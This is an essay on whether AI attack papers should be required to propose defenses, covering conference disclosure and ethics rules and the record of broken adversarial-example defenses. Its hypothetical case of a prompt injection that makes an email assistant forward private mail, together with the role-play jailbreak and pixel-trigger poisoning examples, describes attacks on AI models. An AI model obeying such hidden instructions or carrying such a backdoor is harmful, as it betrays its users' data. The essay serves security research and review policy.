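# Should papers attacking AI systems be required to propose defenses?

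## What attack papers are, and what a defense requirement could ask

An attack paper is a research paper whose main contribution is to show how someone can deliberately make an AI system fail. A defense paper contributes a method for preventing, detecting or limiting such failures. Many papers do both and are classified by their larger contribution. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted over a thousand papers this way. When an attack paper also proposes a fix as a secondary contribution, the fix is an add-on defense.

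Both kinds of paper go through peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and recommend that a conference accept or reject it. Reviewers often ask what defense an attack paper offers. A defense requirement is any rule or reviewing habit that makes publishing an attack depend on offering something to defenders. A conference could make it a written rule, or reviewers could enforce it informally by giving lower scores to papers without a defense. Meeting the requirement might take a paragraph or a year of work, so two people arguing about it can easily have different things in mind.

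### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe the usual example, in which a small, calculated change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) label the panda a gibbon with high confidence.

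A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. For example, a user asks a chatbot for help with a crime, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which one character explains the crime to another, and the chatbot writes it.

In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the user. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For instance, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarize a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness to applications that combine a developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside text in a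 single input.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker poisons an image model so that adding a square of white pixels to a picture makes the model give it whatever label the attacker chose.

Papers on all four usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal.

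### Threat models, adaptive attacks and disclosure

No system withstands everything, so a security claim needs limits. A threat model sets them by stating who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model a defense is hardly a scientific claim, because either no experiment could contradict it or a trivial one could. For example, an attacker with no limits might alter the numbers inside the model. For image classifiers, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than some small amount. By convention, the defender must also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. The defender may keep secret only something like an encryption key, which the attacker cannot extract and the defender can easily replace after a leak. USENIX Security,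 a leading security conference, asks for a threat model in every machine learning submission.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it is meant to defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker builds it after the defender has completely specified the defense, and that only the threat model restricts it. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrates this with a simple cipher. A defender hides messages by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and an attacker works out the number. The defender then switches to 14 places. The old attack stops working, but an attacker who knows about the switch just shifts the letters back by 14. Testing the new cipher against only the old attack would have made it look completely successful.

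Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw about it, then waiting an agreed period before telling the public. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a paper involving the UK's AI Security Institute, is a recent case. At least six weeks before publication, the researchers told the two companies whose systems they had tested about the attack. Both companies reproduced it and began working on mitigations. The public paper leaves out the attack strings, the code and significant details of the algorithm.

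### Five forms of the requirement

A defense requirement could ask the authors of an attack paper to do any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. Discuss possible mitigations in prose.
2. Report how existing defenses fare against the attack.
3. Notify those who can fix the flaw.
4. Propose a new defense.
5. Propose a new defense and show that it survives adaptive attacks.

The order is rough. Writing to a company takes less labor than running experiments, but it brings in outsiders and a delay.

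To illustrate the differences, suppose three doctoral students write a paper on AI assistants that read and answer people's email. They find that a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward private mail to the stranger. The attack succeeds in 60% of 200 trials on two companies' assistants.

If the conference wants only a discussion of mitigations, the students spend an afternoon writing half a page. They suggest that the assistant could ask its user before forwarding anything, or that a filter could screen incoming mail for text that looks like a command. A reviewer can check that the half page exists and that the ideas are not silly, but can't tell whether they work, because the paper contains no evidence either way.

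Testing existing defenses might take a few weeks. The students pick four published filters, install them as their makers recommend and repeat the 200 trials with each. A reviewer can then examine the results and ask why the students chose those four filters and whether they set them up properly. If one filter cuts the success rate from 60% to 5%, but the students only replayed their original emails, the result is a poor guide to how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluation against such non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". A careful reviewer would therefore ask for emails rewritten to get past each filter. The students should be good at that, because it is similar to the work they have already done.

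Under a notification rule, the students write to the two companies, describe the flaw and agree on a date. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, already requires disclosure of vulnerabilities by a fixed point in its review process. A reviewer can check when the students wrote and what the companies answered, but it is harder to judge when authors owe anyone notice. *ADVERSA* (2026) documents jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none of the three companies got advance notice. The paper's stated reason is that the jailbreaks relied on widely known ways of framing a request and that the study identified no new technical vulnerability. That may well be right, but the students could make the same argument, since researchers have known about prompt injection for years. A reviewer would then have to decide how new a flaw must be to require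 notice.

To satisfy a rule that requires a new defense, the students train a small classifier to spot emails that contain instructions for an assistant, and they place it in front of the inbox. The attack's success rate falls from 60% to 3%. A reviewer can check that the classifier is new, that the experiment is sound and that ordinary mail still gets through. A classifier can pass all three checks and still stop hardly any attacks except the students' own emails. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that researchers typically test language model defenses in much this way, against a fixed set of attack strings or a computationally weak search for new ones.

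To meet the strongest form, the students have to freeze the classifier, write down a threat model, and use everything they know about the classifier to try hard to defeat it. If they find a hole and patch it, they have a new defense and need a new adaptive attack. They should also measure how much mail the classifier loses and how much it slows replies. A reviewer can check whether the threat model is realistic and whether the students tailored their attacks to the classifier. The evidence still consists of failed attacks by people who want their defense to work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from major machine learning conferences, even though the papers behind them had attempted adaptive evaluations. They concluded that nobody can automate such testing, because each defense needs attacks tuned to it.

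### Why a defense claim is harder to establish

The students' attack claim is true if one hidden email works, but their defense claim is true only if the classifier catches every email the threat model allows. Zhang calls defensive claims "implicitly universal" and says attack claims "need only be existential".

The image case allows an exact statement. Let *f* be a classifier, *x* a picture and *y* its correct label. Let *D*(*x*, *x′*) measure how far an altered picture *x′* is from the original, and let *ε* be the largest change the threat model permits. For that one picture, the two claims are:

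- Attack: there is some *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.
- Defense: for every *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*, *f*(*x′*) = *y*.

Each is the exact denial of the other, but they take very different amounts of work to check. A reviewer can check the attack by running the model once on the altered picture, whereas checking the defense by brute force would require running it on every permitted alteration. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 color values. If each may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 versions of the picture, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Random sampling does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in a billion, and a real attacker does not pick inputs at random.

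Defense papers seldom claim perfection, so they report something softer. One common measure is the average, over many pictures, of the worst result an attacker can force on each:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ], with the maximum over all *x′* such that *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E stands for the average. The average is easy to compute, but researchers usually cannot compute the maximum exactly, so they substitute the result of the best attack they can find. If that attack is weak, the measured loss is low and the defense looks stronger than it is.

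Goodfellow and Papernot gave an early account of this imbalance in 2017. They wrote that machine learning models mostly work well, but only on a very small share of the inputs they might encounter, and a defender has to worry about the rest. Researchers also lacked the mathematical tools to prove that a defense rules out a whole set of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and Papernot's main example is a family of defenses that they compared to a game of whack-a-mole. These defenses hide the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel, but they don't fix the model's mistakes. An attacker can train a substitute model that imitates the defended one, find adversarial examples for the substitute and try them on the defended model, where they very often work too.

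They did not conclude that attackers must always win. In cryptography, the defender seems to have the advantage under reasonable assumptions, such as a correct implementation. Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any individual in its training data. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, and such a universal claim is justified because it has been proved.

Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers. A limit on pixel changes defines what an image defense must withstand, but someone attempting a jailbreak can type almost anything, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security problems have become less clearly defined and harder to solve and test, and that progress had been slow even on the simple image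 problems of the previous decade.

None of this is an argument against a rule that requires a discussion, a test of existing defenses or a letter to a vendor, because authors can meet such a rule without claiming that anything is secure. The problem arises when a rule requires them to propose a defense of their own.

### The case for a requirement

Attackers can read papers too, and software now does some of the skilled work of turning a paper into a working attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that converts published jailbreak papers into runnable code for safety testing, and *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a similar one that produces reusable testing modules. Both papers warn that this convenience may also make misuse easier. Publication also can't be undone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test in which jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from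 about 11% to 19%, treats disclosure as irreversible and weighs it against the worst realistic harm. If authors give attackers something they can't take back, it seems fair to ask them to help defenders too.

A reader who runs one of those email assistants learns from the 60% success rate that there is reason to worry, but not what to do about it. The students have spent months with the flaw and know it better than anyone, including which variants of the attack failed. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a mitigation to try to break it themselves. The students would be unusually good at this because they have just broken the undefended system.

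### The case against

The main worry is that required defenses will be poor. Students who need a defense to get published will produce one, quite possibly in the last weeks before the deadline, and an operator may install it and stop worrying. Even researchers who chose to work on defenses have a poor record. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most published defenses against adversarial examples to be incorrect. ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* argues that patching a language model against a specific jailbreak does not fix the underlying vulnerability. Zhang wants more defense research but sees some merit in the objection that defenses can be "premature, weak, or misleading" when researchers have not yet mapped the threats.

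Finding a flaw and repairing it can also be different jobs. A real fix for the email assistant might require retraining a model that the students cannot access, or redesigning how the product separates its user's instructions from incoming mail. Zhang writes that finding flaws is often an academic problem, while repairing them can become "an industrial systems problem". Requiring both would exclude people who are good at only one.

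Meeting a strong requirement also takes time. While the students work on their classifier, both assistants stay in service, someone else may find the same flaw, and people who could have helped don't know it exists. Authors can limit the harm in other ways in the meantime. The *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* team watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, and found that the engineers still needed to do substantial further research and development.

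A defense requirement would delay publication longest for flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Opponents think users most need to hear about these flaws, and supporters can answer that publishing attacks on them does the most damage. Choosing between these arguments requires evidence that neither includes, above all on how much attackers learn from papers and how often add-on defenses hold up.

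## What conferences require of attack papers today

Before the submission deadline, conferences publish a call for papers, which lists the topics they want, what every paper must contain and what could get a paper rejected. Under the latest calls from leading security conferences, researchers who submit an attack paper may have to describe the attacker, warn the companies whose products they broke and explain who could get hurt. But USENIX Security, ACM CCS and WOOT, a conference devoted to offensive research, do not require them to propose a defense.

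### The threat model

For its 2026 conference, USENIX required a four-part threat model from every paper on the security of machine learning, and it has kept the rule for 2027. Authors must describe the attackers they have in mind, the parts of the system that are open to attack, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. The last two go beyond the usual definition of a threat model, because they are claims about the attack that authors need evidence for.

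ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has the same four items for its machine learning track and explains what it means by generality. Authors could show, for example, that an attack works across several families of models. Authors who think their paper fits the track without a threat model must justify this in a short statement when they register it.

The students with the email assistant could meet this rule fairly easily. Their attacker is a stranger who knows only the victim's address. The parts open to attack are the incoming mail that the assistant reads and its ability to forward messages. The students tested two companies' products, which is some evidence that the attack generalizes, though weaker if both products run on the same underlying model. As for practicality, the attack takes one email and works 60% of the time.

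CCS also treats papers that present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes" as out of scope. A list of fifty jailbreak prompts that happened to work would probably be out of scope even if it came with a filter that blocked all fifty. CCS lists attack patterns that generalize across models and "principled defenses with clear justification" among the marks of a strong submission. It offers them as alternatives, so an attack paper can be strong by these standards without containing a defense.

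A good threat model is still useful to defenders. Anyone who builds a filter for email assistants next year can learn from the students' paper what kind of attacker it has to stop. Readers can then notice if the builders test the filter against a weaker attacker.

### When authors must tell vendors

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) has tightened its rule on disclosing vulnerabilities. For 2025, it considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations, and authors did not have to tell anyone before they submitted. Under the 2026 *Call for Papers*, authors must disclose vulnerabilities by the time their rebuttal, which answers the reviewers' questions, is due. IEEE S&P has the same deadline for 2027. It strongly recommends disclosing earlier, in time for the original submission, and allows longer delays only in exceptional cases.

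The new rule does not necessarily give vendors more time. In the second review cycle for 2026, rebuttals were due on February 17 and final versions on April 17, with publication immediately after. Authors who told a vendor on the last permitted day would have given it about 59 days, well inside the old range. But reviewers can now find out whether the authors have told the vendor before they decide on the paper. S&P does not accept papers conditionally, so it lets reviewers treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject.

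USENIX was stricter in 2026. It expected researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, and it could reject a paper if they had not done so before submission, unless they made a convincing ethical argument for waiting. It reasoned that attackers may find the same flaw independently, so users are at risk while researchers keep quiet, and that vendors need time to develop a fix. For a flaw in many products, USENIX suggested disclosing it through a coordinating organization, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA. That might suit the students if they suspected that most email assistants had the same problem. Authors also had to state whom they had told and what happened as a result.

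The USENIX timetable leaves a longer gap between submission and publication. Submissions for the second 2026 cycle closed on February 5 and the papers came out on August 12, so a vendor told of a flaw just before the deadline had about six months before the paper was published.

But neither conference controls when an attack becomes public. Both let authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper that reviewers have not yet approved, during review. The students could write to the two companies on Monday, submit on Tuesday and post the paper on Wednesday. By the time reviewers responded, the attack would already be public. They might well object to this timing on ethical grounds, since S&P expects authors to avoid "gratuitous harm to affected users" and USENIX warns against going public before telling those responsible.

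Reviewers also have difficulty checking what authors say about disclosure. Reviewers at these conferences are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so S&P asks authors to leave out full CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers of publicly known software flaws. A reviewer who can't look up the entry depends largely on the authors' own account.

WOOT began in 2007 as the Workshop on Offensive Technologies, and it invites papers on new attacks and on ways to bypass existing protections. Even so, USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Papers* requires authors who deal with vulnerabilities to discuss in detail the steps they have taken, or plan to take, to address them, such as telling the vendor. WOOT also expects authors to put the protection of users first, which it says typically requires disclosure without a lengthy delay.

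CCS requires an ethics section in papers that analyze real-world vulnerabilities. The section should cover the steps the authors took to minimize harm, such as responsible disclosure. For detailed guidance, CCS follows the 2026 USENIX policy. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for IEEE Euro S&P, the European counterpart of IEEE S&P, allows authors to notify vendors during review but does not require it. The organizers may reject a paper that does not adequately discuss its potential harms, however good the science is.

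IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, lists "novel attacks on machine learning" and "novel defenses for machine learning" as separate topics in its short notice for 2026. This suggests that the organizers see an attack as a contribution in its own right, although a list of topics is weak evidence of what a particular paper must contain.

### USENIX's ethics analysis

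*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that both researchers and conferences have found the ethical discussion in security papers insufficient, perhaps because authors do not realize what their work might lead to. For 2026, USENIX required every submission to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Unless authors could justify another approach, they had to carry out a stakeholder analysis, which works roughly as follows:

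1. List everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves.
2. Describe how the experiments may have affected each of them, and how publication may affect them now and later.
3. State the ethical principles involved. USENIX suggests starting with the Menlo Report, a 2012 framework for computing research, whose principles include beneficence and respect for persons.
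4. Describe the possible harms, what the authors did to reduce them and which harms remain. A violation of someone's rights counts even if it causes no tangible damage.
5. Explain the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

For the email assistants, the list would include the users, the people who write to them and the two companies. The students can protect private mail by experimenting on their own accounts, filled with invented messages. They still have to consider the companies, because 200 trials on a live service use someone else's computers and could disturb other customers. USENIX asks for this analysis even when other researchers have already run similar experiments. If the trials break a company's terms of service, the students should also have weighed the risks of breaking them and concluded that doing so was appropriate.

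Publication is the harder decision. The students might conclude that the benefits of publishing outweigh the harms, because companies fix public flaws faster and most users gain. Respect for persons might be a reason not to publish if some users have to keep using the assistant at work and cannot protect themselves. USENIX does not say which principle should take priority. It asks authors to explain how they chose, and reminds them that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it. An honest analysis could therefore support publishing an attack that nobody can fix, or withholding a paper that includes a good defense.

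USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 conference, makes the appendix optional but strongly encourages authors to write one. Reviewers will still evaluate the ethics of every paper, and the committee can reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX now expects most papers that use established methods to need only limited analysis, and wants to save the effort for new or substantial risks. Authors who say too little may have to supply more during review.

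This change also weakens the disclosure rule, which in 2026 was part of the ethics guidelines that authors had to follow. The 2027 call has no disclosure rule of its own and only encourages authors to consult the 2026 guidelines. A reviewer can still object if the students have told nobody, but the students could fairly reply that the call did not require disclosure.

Compulsory ethics sections have been unpopular. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied the ethics policies of four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. USENIX first made the section compulsory in 2025. The rule surprised many authors, and USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. More than half of the interviewees said such sections helped them think about their research. But a former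 or current program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", and two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but the experience is relevant to the weakest form of defense requirement, a compulsory discussion of mitigations. Authors could just as easily copy half a page recommending input filters and user confirmation from one jailbreak paper to the next. A rule might prevent this by requiring authors to connect each suggestion to their own results, but reviewers would then have to check those connections, which takes longer than checking that a section exists.

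Several interviewees preferred a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They thought it would give authors more structure and reduce rejections over formalities. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that oversights in security research on language technology can lead to privacy breaches or the spread of malicious models.

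### Two meanings of "mitigation"

These calls for papers often use the word "mitigation", which can mean either reducing the harm that the research does or repairing the system that the researchers attacked. Someone skimming the calls could easily think that they require defenses.

USENIX used the word "mitigations" in two senses in its 2026 guidelines. Under the heading "Mitigations", it asked authors to describe the harms of their research and the steps they took to reduce them. In its passage on disclosure, it noted that "it can take the responsible parties time to develop mitigations". There the word means repairs, and the responsible parties are those such as the manufacturer. Authors have to start that process by reporting the flaw, but USENIX did not ask them to build the repair.

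The students can reduce the harm of their research by using invented mail, limiting the number of trials and leaving the working attack text out of the paper, but these steps don't make the assistant safer. If the companies made the assistant ask before forwarding anything, that repair would help users even if the students had run their experiments carelessly. Disclosure serves both purposes because it makes publication less dangerous and gives the vendor a chance to fix the product.

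Under S&P's ethics rules for 2027, authors who develop new tools or technologies, including "new modes of attack", should discuss in detail "whether and how these tools could be used for harm". The 2026 rules had no such passage. The new rule also covers tools for privacy and anonymity, which have good uses but can help criminals hide. There is rarely any doubt that an attack could be used for harm, so the useful part of the discussion is how. The students could explain who would want to steal mail this way, how much skill it would take and which users would be easiest to reach. A company could use that to decide how urgently to act, but not what to do.

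### The five forms compared

The table sorts the calls for papers by the five forms of a defense requirement. For S&P, it covers the disclosure rules. "Discuss mitigations" means discussing repairs to the attacked system, and "recommends" includes referring authors to another conference's guidelines.

| Conference | Discuss mitigations | Test existing defenses | Notify those who can fix the flaw | Propose a new defense | Show that it survives adaptive attacks |
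|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security '26 | Omits | Omits | Demands before submission, with justified exceptions | Omits | Omits |
| USENIX Security '27 | Omits | Omits | Recommends, through the 2026 guidelines | Omits | Omits |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Demands an account of steps to address the flaw | Omits | Demands by the rebuttal deadline | Omits | Omits |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Demands an account of steps to address the flaw | Omits | Demands by the rebuttal deadline | Omits | Omits |
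| ACM CCS 2026 | Omits | Omits | Recommends, through the USENIX guidelines for 2026 | Omits | Omits |
| USENIX WOOT '26 | Demands an account of steps to address the flaw | Omits | Demands in most cases | Omits | Omits |
| IEEE Euro S&P 2026 | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |

S&P and WOOT come closest to requiring a discussion of mitigations, but authors can probably satisfy their rules without offering any technical ideas. For example, a paper could describe the steps taken to address a vulnerability by saying, "We reported the flaw to both companies on March 3, and both are working on a fix."

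The empty second column is more surprising, because testing existing defenses would show operators whether the products they can already buy would help. Perhaps organizers assume that good authors will run these tests anyway, or that the tests make no sense for attacks on systems with no published defenses.

Other conferences, or earlier editions of these ones, may have asked for more. Hantke and colleagues analyzed 99 calls for papers from 1998 to 2025, but they coded only passages about ethics, on subjects such as disclosure and human participants. They had no category for countermeasures, so their study doesn't show whether any of those calls required a defense.

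### Sharing the attack code

The calls do not require a defense, but several push authors to release the attack. In 2026, USENIX required authors to share research artifacts, such as code and data, when they submitted a paper, and to keep them public as a condition of acceptance. For an attack paper, the main artifact may be a program that carries out the attack. Euro S&P also expects authors to release code under an open source license by default.

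USENIX let authors withhold artifacts to keep attackers from using them "before defenses are deployed", if they explained why. CCS accepts a similar reason and encourages authors to share a partial or redacted version so that reviewers can still judge the method. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers the artifacts wherever possible, even if the public will never see them.

These exceptions address part of what worries supporters of a defense requirement. If the students keep their program private until the two companies have changed their products, would-be attackers have to rebuild it from the paper, even if software can now do part of that work.

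### Ethics committees

Ethics review at these conferences has become more formal as the conferences have grown. USENIX Security was the first of the four that Hantke and colleagues studied to mention research ethics in its call for papers, in a single sentence in 2013. USENIX and S&P set up research ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees partly linked this to a controversy over a paper S&P had accepted the year before, for which researchers had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux project without its consent.

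A reviewer who has concerns about a paper flags it for the committee. One or two committee members then read it, question the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation. The program chairs make the final decision. At CCS, the track chairs do this work instead. The process depends on reviewers noticing problems, and some interviewees feared that technically minded reviewers would miss some. It also starts after the research is finished, so a committee can get authors to contact a vendor but cannot undo a harmful experiment.

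Interviewees generally wanted conferences to reject unethical work even when the results were important. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that publication puts "a lot of brains working together" on a mitigation, while rejection leaves the authors to find one alone. The researcher was discussing papers that used unethical methods, but the argument applies at least as well to careful attack papers that offer no fix. It assumes that defenders will read the paper and act on it before attackers do.

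### What reviewers can add

Reviewers can want more than the call for papers requires. USENIX told authors that it would judge 2026 papers on originality, relevance, correctness and clarity. The criteria at CCS are practical importance, novelty, good execution and good presentation. A reviewer who thinks an attack without a fix has little practical importance can give it a low score without breaking any rule.

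Authors may learn of such an expectation only when the reviews arrive, which leaves little time to meet it. USENIX no longer offered major revisions in 2026, and authors with a promising paper got at most two weeks to make changes such as clarifying the text or discussing limitations. The students could add half a page on mitigations in that time, but they could hardly train a classifier and test it properly. CCS allows minor experiments in a revision, and authors in its first 2026 cycle had about eight weeks between the decision and the deadline for approval. That might be enough to try a few existing filters.

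S&P is less flexible. For 2027, authors may add new material to a rebuttal only if the reviewers have explicitly asked for it in an interactive exchange. A team that sends in an unrequested defense faces immediate rejection. Authors can't resubmit a rejected paper to S&P until a year after they first submitted it.

Under these timetables, reviewers who insist on a new defense will usually have to reject the paper. Authors who expect this have as much reason to attach a hurried defense as they would if a written rule required one. An unwritten requirement is arguably worse for newcomers than a written one, because they are less likely to know what reviewers expect.

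It is hard to tell from the published record how often this happens. S&P publishes a meta-review of up to 500 words with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors can publish a reply of the same length. A meta-review that listed a missing defense among the concerns would show that S&P reviewers care about this but accepted the paper anyway. But authors see a draft first and can revise the paper in response, and a committee member then removes the concerns they have addressed. A concern that led the authors to add a defense could therefore disappear before publication. Rejected papers get no public meta-review, so outsiders can't see when a missing defense contributed to a rejection.

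## Image classifier defenses that were published and then broken, 2017 to 2024

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers repeatedly tried to break published image classifier defenses and usually succeeded. Nearly all of these defenses were the main subject of their papers, and most had passed peer review at a leading conference. A defense added to an attack paper gets less space and possibly less attention from reviewers, so this record is a reasonable starting point for judging what a defense requirement would produce.

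### What the designers promised

Most of the designers made the same kind of promise. An attacker starts with a picture that the model labels correctly, and may change it in any way that satisfies

max*ᵢ* |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *xᵢ* is one color value in the original picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *x′ᵢ* is the same value after the attack. The attacker can change every value, but none by more than *ε*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, researchers often set the limit at 8/255, or about 0.031. Changes this small are hard to see. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the usual limit is 0.3, which allows changes that are easy to see but leaves the digits readable to people. Some papers limit the overall distance between the two pictures instead.

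The promise itself is a figure for robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. Measuring it takes an actual attack. The standard one is a search that repeats this step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Proj[ *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)) ]

At each step, the attacker uses the gradient, ∇*L*, to move every pixel value a small distance *α* in the direction that increases the model's error, and Proj pulls back any value that passes the limit. After enough steps, the search nearly always finds a picture that fools an undefended model.

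The defenses that Goodfellow and Papernot compared to whack-a-mole stop this search without making the model more reliable. For example, a defender might round every color value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the classifier. A tiny change to the picture then usually makes no difference to the rounded version, so the gradient is zero and the search can't move from its starting point. The defender records a high robust accuracy, but there may be just as many pictures within the limit that the model misclassifies. An attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding during the search and putting it back to check the result.

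### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had gone badly, and several teams were trying to detect and reject such examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the designers trained it but can't see the trained detector.

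Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One team retrained its classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. On MNIST, the new classifier caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the defense. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before. The doctoral students' email filter has much the same design, since it is a second classifier trained to recognize attacks. Carlini and Wagner found detectors of this type the least effective.

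The detector that held up best came from a different team. The detector runs the classifier many times while randomly switching off parts of it, and rejects pictures on which the answers vary too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then realized they had given the search a badly scaled quantity to minimize, and with a better one they succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 they had to change the pictures about five times as much as without the detector, but the changes were still too small to notice. They called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

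If the designers had tried only that first attack, they could have reported in good faith that their detector caught most adaptive attacks. A reviewer would have struggled to tell that the attack was poor. Reviewers often couldn't inspect the code either, because the designers of seven of the ten detectors did not release it, even when Carlini and Wagner asked.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye joined Carlini and Wagner for the next study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed without proof that they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on blocking the attacker's search. Keeping to the threat model in each paper, they broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

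"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) identified three causes of obfuscated gradients, which are gradients that an attacker can't use directly. Some defenses contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. An attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Other defenses add randomness, so that a gradient calculated for one random draw is misleading for the next. The attacker can then average the gradient over many draws. Others pass the picture through such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous, and the attacker can restate the search to avoid that calculation.

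Designers who relied on randomness misjudged what an attacker could do. One team resized each picture by a random amount and added random padding around it. The strongest attack the team tested left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. The team dismissed an attack on all the possible sizes and paddings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his colleagues instead averaged over a sample of them, which reduced accuracy to zero.

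Another team encoded each color value as a string of ones and zeros and also trained the model on adversarial examples. They claimed a robust accuracy of 80%, but the real figure was 30%. A model with the same kind of adversarial training but no encoding reached about 50%, so the encoding had made the model easier to fool.

The study also lists warning signs that a reviewer can look for in a defense paper's own results:

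- A single large step fools the model more often than a search with many steps.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the attacker's success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes does not raise it to 100%, although the attacker could then swap in a different picture.

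Any of these suggests that the search is failing for reasons that have little to do with the model's reliability.

### Thirteen more in 2020

Designers started testing their defenses more seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a post about the study, Carlini (2020) recalled expecting to find that the defenses themselves had "undeniably" improved too. But the team broke all thirteen defenses it chose, and they failed in much the same ways as earlier ones, often because they only blocked the attacker's gradient-based search. Carlini was most worried that the designers had explicitly and wrongly denied this, arguing at length that blocked gradients did not explain their results.

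One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, combines several models and trains them to differ in how they rank the wrong answers. The designers hoped that a change that fooled one model would fail on the others. They reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes limited to 0.01.

Nothing in the design seemed likely to block gradients, and the designers had tried many attacks, but three of the main ones were nearly the same search. Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that when each color value could change by at most 0.02, the ensemble did better than a leading model trained on adversarial examples, which seemed unlikely. They then found that the designers had stopped the three searches after ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change. Starting from the original picture, such a search can change a color value by the full amount only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

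The team then improved the attack a little at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each picture | 7% |
| A second kind of search for the pictures that remained | 5% |
| A few more attempts with the second search | 0% |

The second search works backward, starting from a heavily altered picture that already fools the model and moving toward the original. Most of the attack's success, though, came from running the ordinary search to completion, which the designers could have done themselves.

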